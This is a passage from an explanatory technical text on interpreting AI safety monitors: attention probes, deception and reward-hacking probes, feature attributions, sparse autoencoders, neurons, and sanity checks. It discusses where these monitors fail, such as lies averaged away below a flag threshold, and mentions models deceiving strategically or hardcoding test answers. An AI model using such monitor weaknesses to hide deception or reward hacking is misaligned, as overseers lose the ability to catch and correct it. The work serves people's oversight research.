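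To find which words put the information at a highlighted word, an overseer needs an attribution that goes back through the language model, or a second run on edited text. Bajwa and Poesio's pair of texts amounts to such an edit, and comparing the two attributes the whole difference in score to the persona. An overseer also needs to check how the colors are scaled. Bajwa and Poesio scale the displayed values by their spread within each text, which makes patterns easier to see, but equally bright words in two texts can have different scores.

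### The brightest token in an attention probe

An attention probe has two learned vectors. One determines a weight α_t for each token, and the other determines a value v_t. The weights are positive and add up to 1, and the final score, leaving out any constant, is

s = Σ α_t v_t

Suppose a text has two tokens, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and values of 0.1 and 5.

| Token | Weight | Value | Contribution |
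|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Second | 0.2 | 5 | 1.00 |

On a map of attention weights, the first token is four times as bright as the second, but it contributes only 0.08 of the 1.08 score. The weights also don't show whether a token counts for or against a flag. If the first token's value were −5, its weight would still be 0.8.

A less obvious flaw in the contributions is that a token with a positive contribution can still lower the score. The first token makes a small positive contribution, but it also takes weight away from the second. Removing it would give the second token a weight of 1 and raise the score from 1.08 to 5, assuming the second token's activation stayed the same.

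McKenzie and colleagues show a real example in a prompt about a signal jammer, which the probe classified as low-stakes. The value was highest at "jammer", but the attention weights were highest at "research" and "purposes". A reviewer needs maps of both to understand the decision, because the values would highlight the apparent danger and the attention weights the apparent excuse. A useful single number is α_t(v_t − s), which measures how the score would change if the token attracted slightly more attention. It is −0.78 for the first token in the table and +0.78 for the second.

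Attention weights can still help a developer see which words a probe weights most heavily. In one of Bajwa and Poesio's examples of sycophancy, the probe placed 38% of its attention weight on the word in which the assistant repeated the user's false claim. This weighting was sensible, since most of the reply was a fixed template.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers argued about similar maps before anyone used attention probes as safety monitors. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) examined text classifiers built on recurrent networks, an older design that processes words in sequence. They asked whether attention weights agreed with other measures of importance and whether changing the weights would change the predictions.

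Attention weights and gradients agreed only weakly. On movie reviews, their average rank correlation was 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. It rose to about 0.65 when Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with a simple encoder that processed each word separately. They suspected that the recurrent network caused the weak agreement, since each of its internal states can contain information from every word in the text.

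They could also change the weights drastically without affecting the prediction. In one negative review, the original weights emphasized "waste" and an alternative set emphasized "was", but the classifier's output was 0.01 in both cases. This is possible because an average review in their data has 179 tokens, each with its own weight. The weights must sum to 1 and produce the same score, which leaves 177 independent directions in which they can change.

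In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted Jain and Wallace's evidence on correlations but not their argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention could be one valid explanation without being the only one.

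Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained complete models to make the same predictions with different attention weights. They found such models, but the weights differed less from the originals than weights chosen separately for each text. They then gave the weights to a simple classifier that processed each word without its context. On movie reviews, it reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from the alternative model. The original weights clearly contain information about which words indicate sentiment, but that doesn't mean they show which words moved the original model's score.

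Another of their tests is worth running on any attention-based monitor. They retrained the model with all the attention weights fixed to be equal. On a task that separated world news from business news, F1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so attention contributed almost nothing there and its weights could explain very little.

Later work did not settle the dispute. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) describes an experiment in which Serrano and Smith often had to remove many tokens before a classifier's decision changed, although high-weight tokens generally had more influence than low-weight ones. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questions why anyone would use attention as an explanation when methods designed to measure importance are available. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) concludes that neither side has conclusive theoretical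 support. Researchers still use attention as an explanation. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) does so with attention to sentences in legal cases, and checks the explanation by removing the sentences with the highest weights.

The argument over attention weights is largely avoidable for an attention probe, because a program can compute every token's value and contribution exactly. But Jain and Wallace's concern about mixed information still applies, because the exact contribution from a position does not come from the word there alone.

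### Deception probes with sensible colors and wrong verdicts

A map can be accurate and look reasonable even when the flag is wrong. Apollo Research's *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025) describes several failures of logistic-regression probes on Llama-3.3-70B. Some probes fired when the model honestly confessed to an earlier deception. A map of such a confession might highlight the words that admit the lie, and an overseer could easily take those words as support for the flag. The probes also scored deceptive responses much higher than responses to ordinary, unrelated requests, but this may be partly because they detect text about deception.

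In other cases the token scores were reasonable but their average was wrong. For example, if a 60-token answer contains a six-token lie whose tokens each score 4, and the other 54 tokens each score −1, the mean is −0.5. A monitor with a threshold of zero would miss the lie, although a map of the token scores would show it clearly. An overseer who reviews only flagged texts would never see that map.

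Apollo Research found no easy explanation for a third kind of failure, in which a probe fired on a plainly honest response, even though token scores were available for these texts. Seeing where a probe fires therefore doesn't always reveal why it fires.

One of Apollo Research's most accurate probe designs can't show which words in a response led to a flag. It adds a question after the response asking whether the response was deceptive, fills in the answer "No", and reads the activations there. This probe separated deceptive responses from ordinary ones almost perfectly, but the tokens it scores belong to the added exchange, not the response.

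### Integrated gradients and Shapley values on the same classifier

Text classifiers usually give the whole text one score rather than scoring each token, so an overseer can use integrated gradients or Shapley values to highlight words. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) applied both methods to a classifier of toxic comments. They trained RoBERTa, a small model, on 20,000 comments from news websites and tested it on 4,000 others. It labeled 94% of the test comments correctly, but 92% of the comments were harmless, and it missed 120 of the 316 toxic ones.

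The Shapley values concentrated on a few explicit words, such as insults. Integrated gradients spread the attribution over more of the text. For one harmless comment, the highest values went to "away", "war", "to" and "firms". A moderator would learn very little from these words. According to Dhara and Sheth, Shapley values are easier to read, but integrated gradients capture more context.

Their evidence doesn't establish this. They compared selected cases by eye and didn't test whether either method matched the classifier's computation. Their detailed examples also differ, because the Shapley charts are for comments the classifier called toxic, while the integrated gradients list is for a harmless one. If the classifier did rely on a single insult, a chart concentrated on that insult would be faithful, and spreading the weight over the context would not make a chart better.

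The two methods can also give different results when both are computed correctly. Suppose a score is u²v, where u and v are the strengths of two words, both 1 in the text and 0 in the baseline. Integrated gradients assigns 2/3 to the first word and 1/3 to the second, while Shapley values assign 1/2 to each. The results differ because integrated gradients strengthens both words gradually and together, while the Shapley calculation switches each word fully on or off. In real text, the gradual path passes through mixtures of embeddings that don't correspond to any words, and switching words off usually creates texts with missing words, which can also distort scores.

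Such disagreements are common. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods, which found median rank correlations below 0.5 between methods often treated as interchangeable. It argues that a disagreement is informative only if the methods use the same baseline, the same path to the input and the same way of altering features. An auditor should first check that both charts explain the same output, since one may explain a probability and the other a logit. The charts should also split the text the same way, into whole words or tokens. If they still differ, the auditor should edit the disputed words and rerun the monitor rather than average the charts, because the average has no clear meaning.

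### A guardrail trained to label words

Developers can train a monitor to produce highlights itself instead of calculating them afterward. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) does this with LEG, a small text classifier that labels a prompt, and each word in it, as safe or unsafe. The words it labels unsafe serve as the explanation.

The training data already had labels for prompts but not for words, so Islam and Surdeanu used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to create them:

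1. They asked why a prompt was safe and requested a list of the words responsible.
2. They asked the same model why the prompt was unsafe, with the same request.
3. If both answers agreed with the prompt's known label, despite the false assumption in one question, they kept the words that appeared in both lists.
4. Otherwise, they used the prompt without word labels.

For a request to hack into an account and steal personal data, the shared items were "hack" and "steal personal data". The procedure produced word labels for 66% to 86% of the prompts, depending on the dataset. One human expert also labeled 50 prompts from each of three test sets. The expert's labels agreed moderately with GPT-4o-mini's, scoring 0.44 to 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most disagreements were about where a phrase began or ended.

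These labels record which words GPT-4o-mini associates with danger. GPT-4o-mini had no access to LEG, so the labels contain no information about how LEG reaches its decisions. LEG's ability to reproduce the labels is therefore evidence that its explanations are plausible, but not that they are faithful.

The same problem affects Islam and Surdeanu's comparison with other methods. On the AEGIS2.0 dataset, the largest version of LEG matched the word labels with an F1 score of 80, compared with 46 for SHAP and 32 for LIME. But LEG was trained on labels of this kind, while SHAP and LIME explained the decisions of a separate classifier that was not. If that classifier relied on a word GPT-4o-mini had not listed, a faithful attribution would score lower for highlighting it.

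LEG's design doesn't guarantee faithfulness either. A shared encoder turns the prompt into one vector per token. One output layer labels each token from its vector, while another classifies the prompt from a weighted average of all the vectors. The prompt classifier doesn't use the token labels, so replacing the token-labeling layer's weights with random numbers after training wouldn't change the verdict on any prompt.

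Islam and Surdeanu therefore tested the connection by masking the words that LEG most confidently labeled unsafe and classifying the prompts again. The table gives the largest LEG model's F1 score for unsafe prompts when it was trained and tested on the same dataset.

| Words masked | AEGIS2.0 | WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88 | 88 |
| 1 | 66 | 84 |
| 2 | 50 | 80 |
| 3 | 38 | 78 |

The paper concludes that the explanations are faithful. The results show that the prompt classifier responds to changes in these words, especially on AEGIS2.0. On WildGuardMix, however, the classifier keeps most of its performance without the top three words, so other parts of the prompt must often be enough for the decision.

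The test also doesn't compare this drop with the drop from masking the same number of other words, so some of it could come from the masks themselves. More importantly, removing "steal" from a request to steal data removes much of the danger, so any good classifier should become less likely to flag the request. A list of dangerous words written by someone who had never seen LEG would probably pass the same test.

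A more informative comparison would mask words chosen by several methods, including random choice and a word-labeling model trained separately from the prompt classifier. Islam and Surdeanu already used such a model as a baseline for matching the word labels. If masking the words that model chose lowered LEG's performance as much as masking the words LEG chose, the test could not show that LEG's labels reflect its own decisions.

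A developer could also check LEG's word labels directly against its prompt layer. That layer works like an attention probe, so the difference between its logits for "unsafe" and "safe" is a weighted sum of token values plus a constant. The developer could calculate each token's exact contribution to that difference and see whether the words LEG labels unsafe contribute most. This would still not trace the decision to individual words, because the encoder mixes information between tokens, but it would show when the two output layers rely on different parts of the prompt.

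## Explaining a probe by named internal features

Highlighted words show where a probe responded, but not what it detected. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can show more directly what the probe detected. It is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of learned directions, called features, many of which people can name. An overseer could then see that a flag came mostly from a "passwords" feature instead of from coordinate 1,417 of the activation.

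### Splitting the score

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder calculates a strength f_i for each feature i by applying a learned linear function to the activation h and replacing negative results with zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction d_i by its strength and adds up the results, together with a constant vector c. This sum, the reconstruction, is close to h but rarely equal to it, so an exact equation needs an error vector e:

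h = Σ f_i d_i + c + e

Developers train the SAE to keep e small while penalizing the total strength of the features, which leaves most of them at zero. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token.

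For a linear probe with score s = w·h + b, substituting the equation for h gives

s = Σ f_i (w·d_i) + (w·c + b) + w·e

Each term in the sum is one feature's contribution, relative to a baseline in which every feature has a strength of zero. The part in brackets is constant across inputs, and w·e is a remainder that no feature explains. To compare a flagged conversation with ordinary traffic instead, an overseer would subtract each feature's average strength from f_i. The constant then cancels, and the remainder becomes the difference between this conversation's w·e and the average w·e.

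### Alignment and contribution

The quantity w·d_i is the feature's alignment with the probe. It is how much the score rises when the feature's strength increases by 1, and it doesn't depend on the flagged text. Ranking features by alignment can therefore give a very different list from ranking them by contribution, as in this invented example:

| Feature | Alignment w·d_i | Strength f_i | Contribution |
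|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Passwords | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Fiction | −1.0 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Urgent requests | 0.5 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The two rankings are exact opposites when signs are ignored. A dashboard that listed features by alignment would put "malware" first, although the text did not activate that feature. The contributions sum to 1.9, and adding the constant of −1.0 and the remainder of 0.9 gives a score of 1.8.

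Alignments also depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. Doubling the length of d_i and halving f_i doubles the alignment but leaves the contribution unchanged, so alignments are comparable only if all the directions have the same length.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of ranking for a probe that separates true statements from false ones. To account for strengths, they trained a mask that gives each feature a weight between 0 and 1, so that a few weighted contributions nearly reproduce the probe's score. Only 3 of the mask's top 16 features were among the 16 with the largest alignments.

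Naming features doesn't make a probe's explanation more stable, either. Tiwari and colleagues also considered logistic-regression probes for the same task, with penalties of different strengths. All of them classified at least 98% of the training examples correctly. But of the top 30 features for the probe without a penalty, about 23 stayed in the top 30 under the weakest penalty, 18 under a stronger one and only 4 under the strongest. They therefore left logistic regression out of their main experiments and used a probe that doesn't require choosing a penalty strength.

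### The unexplained remainder

The part of a probe's margin that the SAE's features leave unexplained can be larger than the part they explain. Tiwari and colleagues found this with a reward hacking probe that other researchers had trained on layer 20 of Qwen3-8B, an open language model. Reward hacking here means writing code that passes the visible tests by hardcoding their answers. The probe's margin was 3.84 on the raw activations but only 1.00 on the SAE's reconstructions of them, so 74% of the margin came from the reconstruction error.

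They then removed the 50 features that a trained mask had ranked highest. This flipped 32.7% of the probe's predictions on the reconstruction but only 2.1% of those on the raw activation. Removing more features flipped at most 4.5% of the predictions on the raw activation.

Because the probe is linear, subtracting the same features changes both scores by the same amount, and a margin of 1.00 on reconstructions is much easier to overturn than one of 3.84 on raw activations. The 50 features explain very little about the deployed monitor, which scores raw activations. An auditor who tested them only on reconstructions would wrongly conclude that they explain the monitor well.

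The usual measures of an SAE's quality don't reveal this problem. Templeton and colleagues' SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations, but that figure covers all directions, and a probe uses just one. Suppose activations have a variance of 99 along one direction and 1 along another. An SAE that reproduced only the first direction would explain 99% of the variance, but none of the variation in the score of a probe that used only the second.

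SAEs leave out some information that the language model itself uses. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (Bushnaq, 2024) estimates that replacing one layer's activations with reconstructions from the best SAEs of the time made a language model predict text only about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. This is a rough extrapolation, and newer SAEs may do better.

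SAE features may explain a safety monitor poorly if it detects a rare subject. Templeton and colleagues found that the rarer a concept is, the more features an SAE generally needs before one of them represents it. An SAE trained on ordinary text might therefore have no feature for an unusual laboratory technique that a biological weapons monitor detects. The technique's contribution would end up in the remainder, or in features for related but harmless subjects.

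A monitoring team can calculate the remainder, w·e, for each flag by running the SAE once, and can show it next to the named features. In the example above, the named features and the constant add up to 0.9, so if the monitor's threshold were 1, they would not be enough to trigger the flag without the remainder.

### Split and merged concepts

An SAE can divide one concept among several features, which makes the concept look less important than it is. If five features for different mentions of passwords contribute 0.4 each and a feature for urgency contributes 0.6, a sorted chart puts urgency first, even though passwords contribute 2.0 in total.

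Such near-duplicates occur in *Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026), which used SAE features to predict how risky an AI agent's next tool call would be. The five leading features it lists for the open model Gemma 3 27B all concern passwords, logins or account security. An overseer can easily group these five, but grouping hundreds of features requires many judgments about which names mean the same thing.

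SAEs can also merge concepts that usually occur together. Suppose password requests and urgency have perpendicular directions d₁ and d₂, each of length 1, and nearly all password requests in the SAE's training data are urgent. Representing both with separate features takes a total strength of 2. One feature with the direction (d₁ + d₂)/√2 needs a strength of only √2, or about 1.41, so merging them reduces the penalty on strength.

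An attribution can credit a merged feature for something that isn't in the text. For example, suppose a probe responds only to password requests, with w·d₁ = 2 and w·d₂ = 0. An urgent message without a password request has the activation d₂, so w·h is 0. If the encoder measures how far the activation extends along the merged direction, the merged feature has a strength of 0.71 and contributes 1. The remainder contributes −1, which cancels it. An overseer who saw only the features would think that an "urgent password request" had raised the score.

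It is unclear how often this happens with safety probes. Tiwari and colleagues cite a study by Chaudhary and Geiger in which open SAEs for the small language model GPT-2 struggled to separate facts that can be changed independently.

### Names written from the strongest examples

Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. Templeton and colleagues show examples from each feature's top 20 texts. They also had a language model grade, from 0 to 3, how well a proposed description matched the text that activated the feature. High grades show that the concept is usually present when the feature is active, but not that the feature is active whenever the concept is present. So an overseer can't conclude that the probe detected no deception just because no "deception" feature appears in an explanation.

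A feature's name may not fit a flagged text that activates the feature much more weakly than the examples used to name it. Anyone who relies on the name should check it against texts that activate the feature about as strongly as the flagged one.

Tatsat and Shater labeled the features by having a language model summarize the strongest examples of each. They describe these labels as "brief interpretability anchors", not definitive names. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B, the leading features for risky tool calls include "motivation / overcoming challenges" and "notable figures, formal declarations". A reviewer would learn little from these labels. They might be wrong, or they might correctly describe something that happened to accompany risky calls in the training data.

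Some probes don't closely match any feature. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar et al., 2026) examined a probe that distinguishes evaluation prompts from deployment prompts in the small model Gemma-3-1B-Instruct. The SAE feature closest to the probe's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.198 with it, which accounts for only about 4% of the direction's squared length.

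The leading features mostly represented formatting. Some corresponded to digits and capital letters, and others to fragments of text in various scripts. The only one with a clear meaning corresponded to words for "statement" in English, Hindi and Spanish. Its average strength was 12.3 on evaluation prompts in a benchmark format but 0.04 on those in a casual format. It would therefore be wrong to name this feature "evaluation", because it seems to represent a style of benchmark question.

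Nayan and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, and it doesn't show which features contributed most to the probe's score. They ranked features by cosine similarity with the probe and, separately, by the difference in average strength between evaluation and deployment prompts. The two tables of top features don't overlap. Multiplying each feature's alignment by its difference in strength would have given its contribution to the difference in average score.

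The baseline matters here too. One feature had an average strength of 42.1 on evaluation prompts and 36.1 on deployment prompts, so a comparison with the average deployment prompt would count only the difference of 6.0.

### Training the monitor on features from the start

Developers can eliminate the remainder by training a probe on the feature strengths instead of the activation. Its score is

s = Σ v_i f_i + b

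where v_i is the probe's weight for feature i. Apart from the constant, the features account for the entire score, because the probe has no other input.

Tatsat and Shater built two monitors of this kind. Just before an agent acts, one predicts whether it needs a tool and the other whether its next tool call carries low, medium or high risk. They also trained probes on the raw activations, which were more accurate on held-out data from the same source:

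| Measure | Gemma 3 27B, raw | Gemma 3 27B, SAE | GPT-OSS 20B, raw | GPT-OSS 20B, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool need, accuracy | 81.0% | 71.4% | 81.8% | 75.3% |
| Tool risk, accuracy | 96.3% | 88.5% | 94.0% | 90.3% |
| Tool risk, macro-F1 | 0.855 | 0.668 | 0.799 | 0.699 |

(The paper's main table has lower macro-F1 scores for the SAE probes, but its counts of correct and incorrect predictions match the ones here.)

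The accuracy figures for risk make the SAE probes look better than they are. Most tool calls in the test data were low-risk, so a monitor that always predicted "low" would have been right 86.7% of the time for Gemma and 88.8% for GPT-OSS. The SAE probes were more accurate than this by less than two percentage points. When tested without retraining on a different benchmark, they did worse than the raw probes in three of four comparisons and better in one.

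Tatsat and Shater accept this drawback because the features give auditors something to inspect. But the explanations can be long, since the probes use between 200 and 2,000 features. In a test on ten decisions per model, removing the top 10 features reversed four of the tool-need decisions for GPT-OSS, while removing the top 200 reversed only one for Gemma. The test used general rankings of the features, so a shorter list might be enough if features were ranked by their contribution to each decision. The test also measured only the effect on the monitor's output, because Tatsat and Shater didn't change the agent's activations and rerun the agent.

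Even an exact explanation can reflect how developers labeled the training data. Tatsat and Shater assigned risk levels using keywords for the tools, and the high-risk group included tools named "modifypassword" and "forgotpassword", so it is unsurprising that password features lead the list for Gemma. These features help predict the labels but are of little use in judging whether a particular password change is dangerous. Some of the named features could also be suppressor variables.

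The loss of accuracy may be avoidable. Tillman and Mossing found that SAE probes outperformed probes on raw activations in tests that included detecting harassment and violence. They used each feature's highest strength at any token in the passage, and kept about 1,000 of the SAE's 512,000 features. They report that earlier comparisons found little or no benefit from SAEs unless researchers took this maximum.

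Tatsat and Shater instead averaged the activations over the last 32 tokens before running the SAE, which can erase a brief signal. Suppose a feature's encoder subtracts 1 from its input and replaces negative results with zero. If the input is 4 at one token and 0 at the other 31, the feature has a strength of 3 at that token. But the average input is 0.125, so the feature has a strength of zero after averaging. The averaging might explain part of the difference between the two studies, though they also used different models and tasks.

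Taking the maximum also helps an overseer, because each feature's contribution comes from the token where it was strongest. A dashboard can therefore show both the feature's name and its place in the text.

### Neurons as the units of explanation

SAEs became popular because individual neurons, the units in a language model's MLP layers, seemed too hard to interpret. In late 2026, researchers at Anthropic and the interpretability company Goodfire argued that neurons are much easier to interpret than earlier studies had suggested.

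For probes, neurons could reduce the need for an approximate reconstruction. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) explains that a neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by the neuron's activation level, to the activations that pass through the model. If the level is a and the vector is o, the neuron contributes a(w·o) to the score of a linear probe with weights w in a later layer. This contribution is exact in a model that simply adds its layers' outputs together. Neurons don't explain the whole score, because the attention layers and the token's initial embedding also contribute to it.

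Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, makes the broadest case for neurons. He estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A 2023 project that he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

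The new figures come from preliminary audits. Cammarata cautions that they depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be before researchers ignore it. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic but weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. An overseer who read "Titanic" next to a small contribution could easily be misled, as with SAE features.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied both what makes neurons fire and what neurons add to a model's activations. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

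One of their examples shows how a name based on a neuron's inputs can leave out what the neuron adds. A neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" in both a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John. "John" would be a better name for what the neuron adds, but an overseer still couldn't tell from it whether the flagged conversation was about password cracking or the Bible.

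Even if most neurons have clear names, an explanation might need too many of them. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to Cammarata's essay, reports that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one model raised its loss, a measure of prediction error, by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same limit on loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share needed at each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest, because it has far more in total. A particular probe's score may depend on far fewer neurons than the model's predictions do, but these results give little reason to expect a short list.

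Neuron names may also be inaccurate on unusual inputs. testingthewaters (2026), in a reply to Goodfire in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate problems in unexpected situations. A description that fits a neuron's behavior on ordinary text might not fit its behavior on a new kind of jailbreak, where an overseer most needs it.

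Shone and Dunlap also tested neurons directly as detectors of harmful text. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons using each neuron's description, the examples that activate it most strongly, and what it adds to the model's output. The chosen neurons generally did better than keyword search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labeled examples. A developer with labeled examples would therefore usually lose some accuracy by using such neurons as the monitor.

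## Sanity checks with random models and shuffled labels

A list of named features or highlighted words can look convincing even if it has little to do with what a monitor learned. To test for this, an auditor can erase what the monitor learned, for example by replacing its weights with random numbers, and then recompute the explanation. If the explanation stays the same, it cannot have depended on what the monitor learned.

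### Two tests from image recognition

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) developed this idea for saliency maps, which are attributions to the pixels of an image. The first test randomized a trained network's weights one layer at a time, starting with the output layer, until no learned weights remained. After each step, the researchers recomputed the map for the same image and compared it with the original map. They also randomized single layers while leaving the others intact.

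In their second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it reproduced more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network has to memorize the labels, and it does no better than guessing on new images. If its maps resemble those of a network trained on the true labels, the maps can't explain how the images relate to their true labels.

They measured similarity by the rank correlation between two maps, with and without the signs of the attributions, and by two measures of visual resemblance. Plain gradients passed both tests, and so did GradCAM, which traces the score back only to the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. They also resembled the output of an edge detector, which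 outlines objects without a trained model.

Integrated gradients and gradient times input had mixed results. When the attributions kept their signs, their correlation with the original maps fell to about zero almost as soon as Adebayo and colleagues randomized the top layers. The absolute values stayed similar, and the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized. Both methods multiply a gradient by the input's difference from a baseline, which doesn't depend on the network.

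The same thing can happen with the exact attribution of a linear probe, as in this invented example:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference from baseline | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Contributions with trained weights (0.5, −1, 2) | 5 | −1 | 0.2 |
| Contributions with random weights (−0.8, 0.6, 1) | −8 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The signs of features 1 and 2 differ between the two probes, but the ranking by size is identical. Each attribution is exact for its own probe. But a dashboard that showed only the size of each contribution would look much the same for a probe that had learned nothing. Rescaling the coordinates to equal variance before fitting the probe reduces this problem.

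### Explanations that shouldn't change

A method can also fail these tests when its maps are correct. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an image of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit. A correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, and a correct map for a random network may do so too, which would make the two maps similar.

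They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should respond to only part of the image. In one, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digit images, and trained one network to identify what had been added and another to identify the digit. In another, they combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant part in these tasks, and it passed the test it had failed before, because its maps for the trained network looked clearly different from its maps for a random one.

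Yona and Greenfeld express the problem in causal terms. The task influences both what the trained network learns and which images it receives, so a comparison on a single task mixes the two influences. They propose averaging over tasks:

Λ(x) = Σ_t [ S(x; M_t) − S(x; M′) ] × Pr(T = t | X = x)

Here S(x; M) is the map for image x and network M, M_t is a network trained on task t, and M′ is a random network. The last factor is the probability that an image like x comes from task t. A method is insensitive to the network if Λ(x) is zero.

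This makes the test easier to pass, since a method needs to respond to the network on only some of the tasks. Yona and Greenfeld suspect that the requirement may be too weak to distinguish between methods. They compared only two methods and judged the differences from example maps. An auditor also needs to know whether a method is informative about the monitor in use, and a method that works on a specially designed task may not be.

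The best test cases are conversations in which a correct explanation would have to change when a random monitor replaces the trained one. A one-line request for malware has few words to highlight, so the two monitors could easily produce similar maps. A long conversation that is harmless except for one sentence is a better test, because a random monitor would single out that sentence only by chance.

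### The same tests on text

Results from images don't necessarily apply to text. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) repeated the tests with a BERT model that classified the sentiment of sentences. When they randomized the weights, the median cosine similarity between the old and new integrated gradients was close to zero. The explanations also looked quite different when they trained the model on shuffled labels, so integrated gradients passed both tests.

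They explain the difference by how programs compute a token's attribution. A token's embedding has hundreds of coordinates, and the program adds their contributions into one number. Positive and negative contributions partly cancel, so less of the input's structure remains. On images, removing the multiplication by the input roughly halved one measure of visual similarity between the attribution maps before and after randomization.

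This is encouraging for text-based monitors, but cosine similarity depends on the signs of the attributions. If a rare word has an unusually large embedding, its attribution could be large for almost any set of weights, with a sign that varies at random. The cosine similarity would be near zero on average, yet a display that showed importance without signs would highlight the word almost every time. An auditor should therefore also compare the sizes of the attributions. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend comparing explanations with and without the multiplication by the input.

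### What a passed test leaves open

Passing the tests shows only that an explanation depends on the weights or labels, not that it depends on them in the right way. A method that reversed the sign of every attribution would pass, and so would a program that used the weights only to seed a random number generator.

A linear probe's exact contributions generally pass these checks if the comparison includes signs. Even the contribution of a suppressor variable, such as the topic feature in the earlier chemistry example, would pass, because random weights would change it. Attributions can also be altered without changing a model's predictions.

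### Control tasks for probes

When a monitor is a probe on a language model's activations, an auditor can randomize either the probe or the model. Randomizing the probe tests whether the explanation describes the probe. To test whether the probe's success reveals anything about the monitored model, the auditor has to change the labels or the model.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test that changes the labels. They studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from its activation. Such a probe could succeed by memorizing that "walk" is usually a verb, without using any information about grammar. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes the procedure in two steps:

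1. Assign each word in the vocabulary a random label.
2. Give every occurrence of the word that label, whatever its role in the sentence.

A probe trained on these labels can succeed only by recognizing words. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Suppose one probe scores 97% on the real task and 95% on the control, and another scores 94% and 60%. The first is more accurate on the real task, but its selectivity is 2 points, compared with 34 for the second.

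In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang found that popular probes on ELMo, an early language model, were not selective. Probes on its first layer were slightly more accurate than those on its second, but much less selective. Linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy, which is a reason to prefer linear probes when the explanation matters.

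Selectivity depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives a strong version of the usual interpretation, treating high selectivity as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the property. But *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task fell substantially when the probes used a random model's activations. Activations that preserve the identity of each word make the control task easier, which lowers selectivity even if the probe stays the same.

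*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task may be too easy to resemble real language. A probe that memorizes every word makes mistakes only on words it has never seen. If 4% of the test words are new and the probe gets three quarters of them wrong, it still scores 97%.

A safety monitor needs a different control, because whole conversations rarely recur. If an auditor shuffles the labels of individual conversations, no probe can do better than chance on new ones. But prompt templates, topics and data sources recur, so the auditor could instead give each template a random label and split its conversations between training and test data. A probe that scores 90% on this task can recognize templates. Its accuracy on the real labels might then come from recognizing templates whose conversations are mostly harmful or mostly harmless.

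Shuffling the labels one by one is still useful for testing an explanation. A linear probe with more coordinates than training examples can usually fit any set of labels perfectly, including shuffled ones. The probe trained on shuffled labels also has exact contributions and a list of top features, some of which may have names like "passwords". If reviewers find that list as convincing as the one from the real probe, their impression is not evidence that the real list is sound.

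### A sentiment probe on a random network

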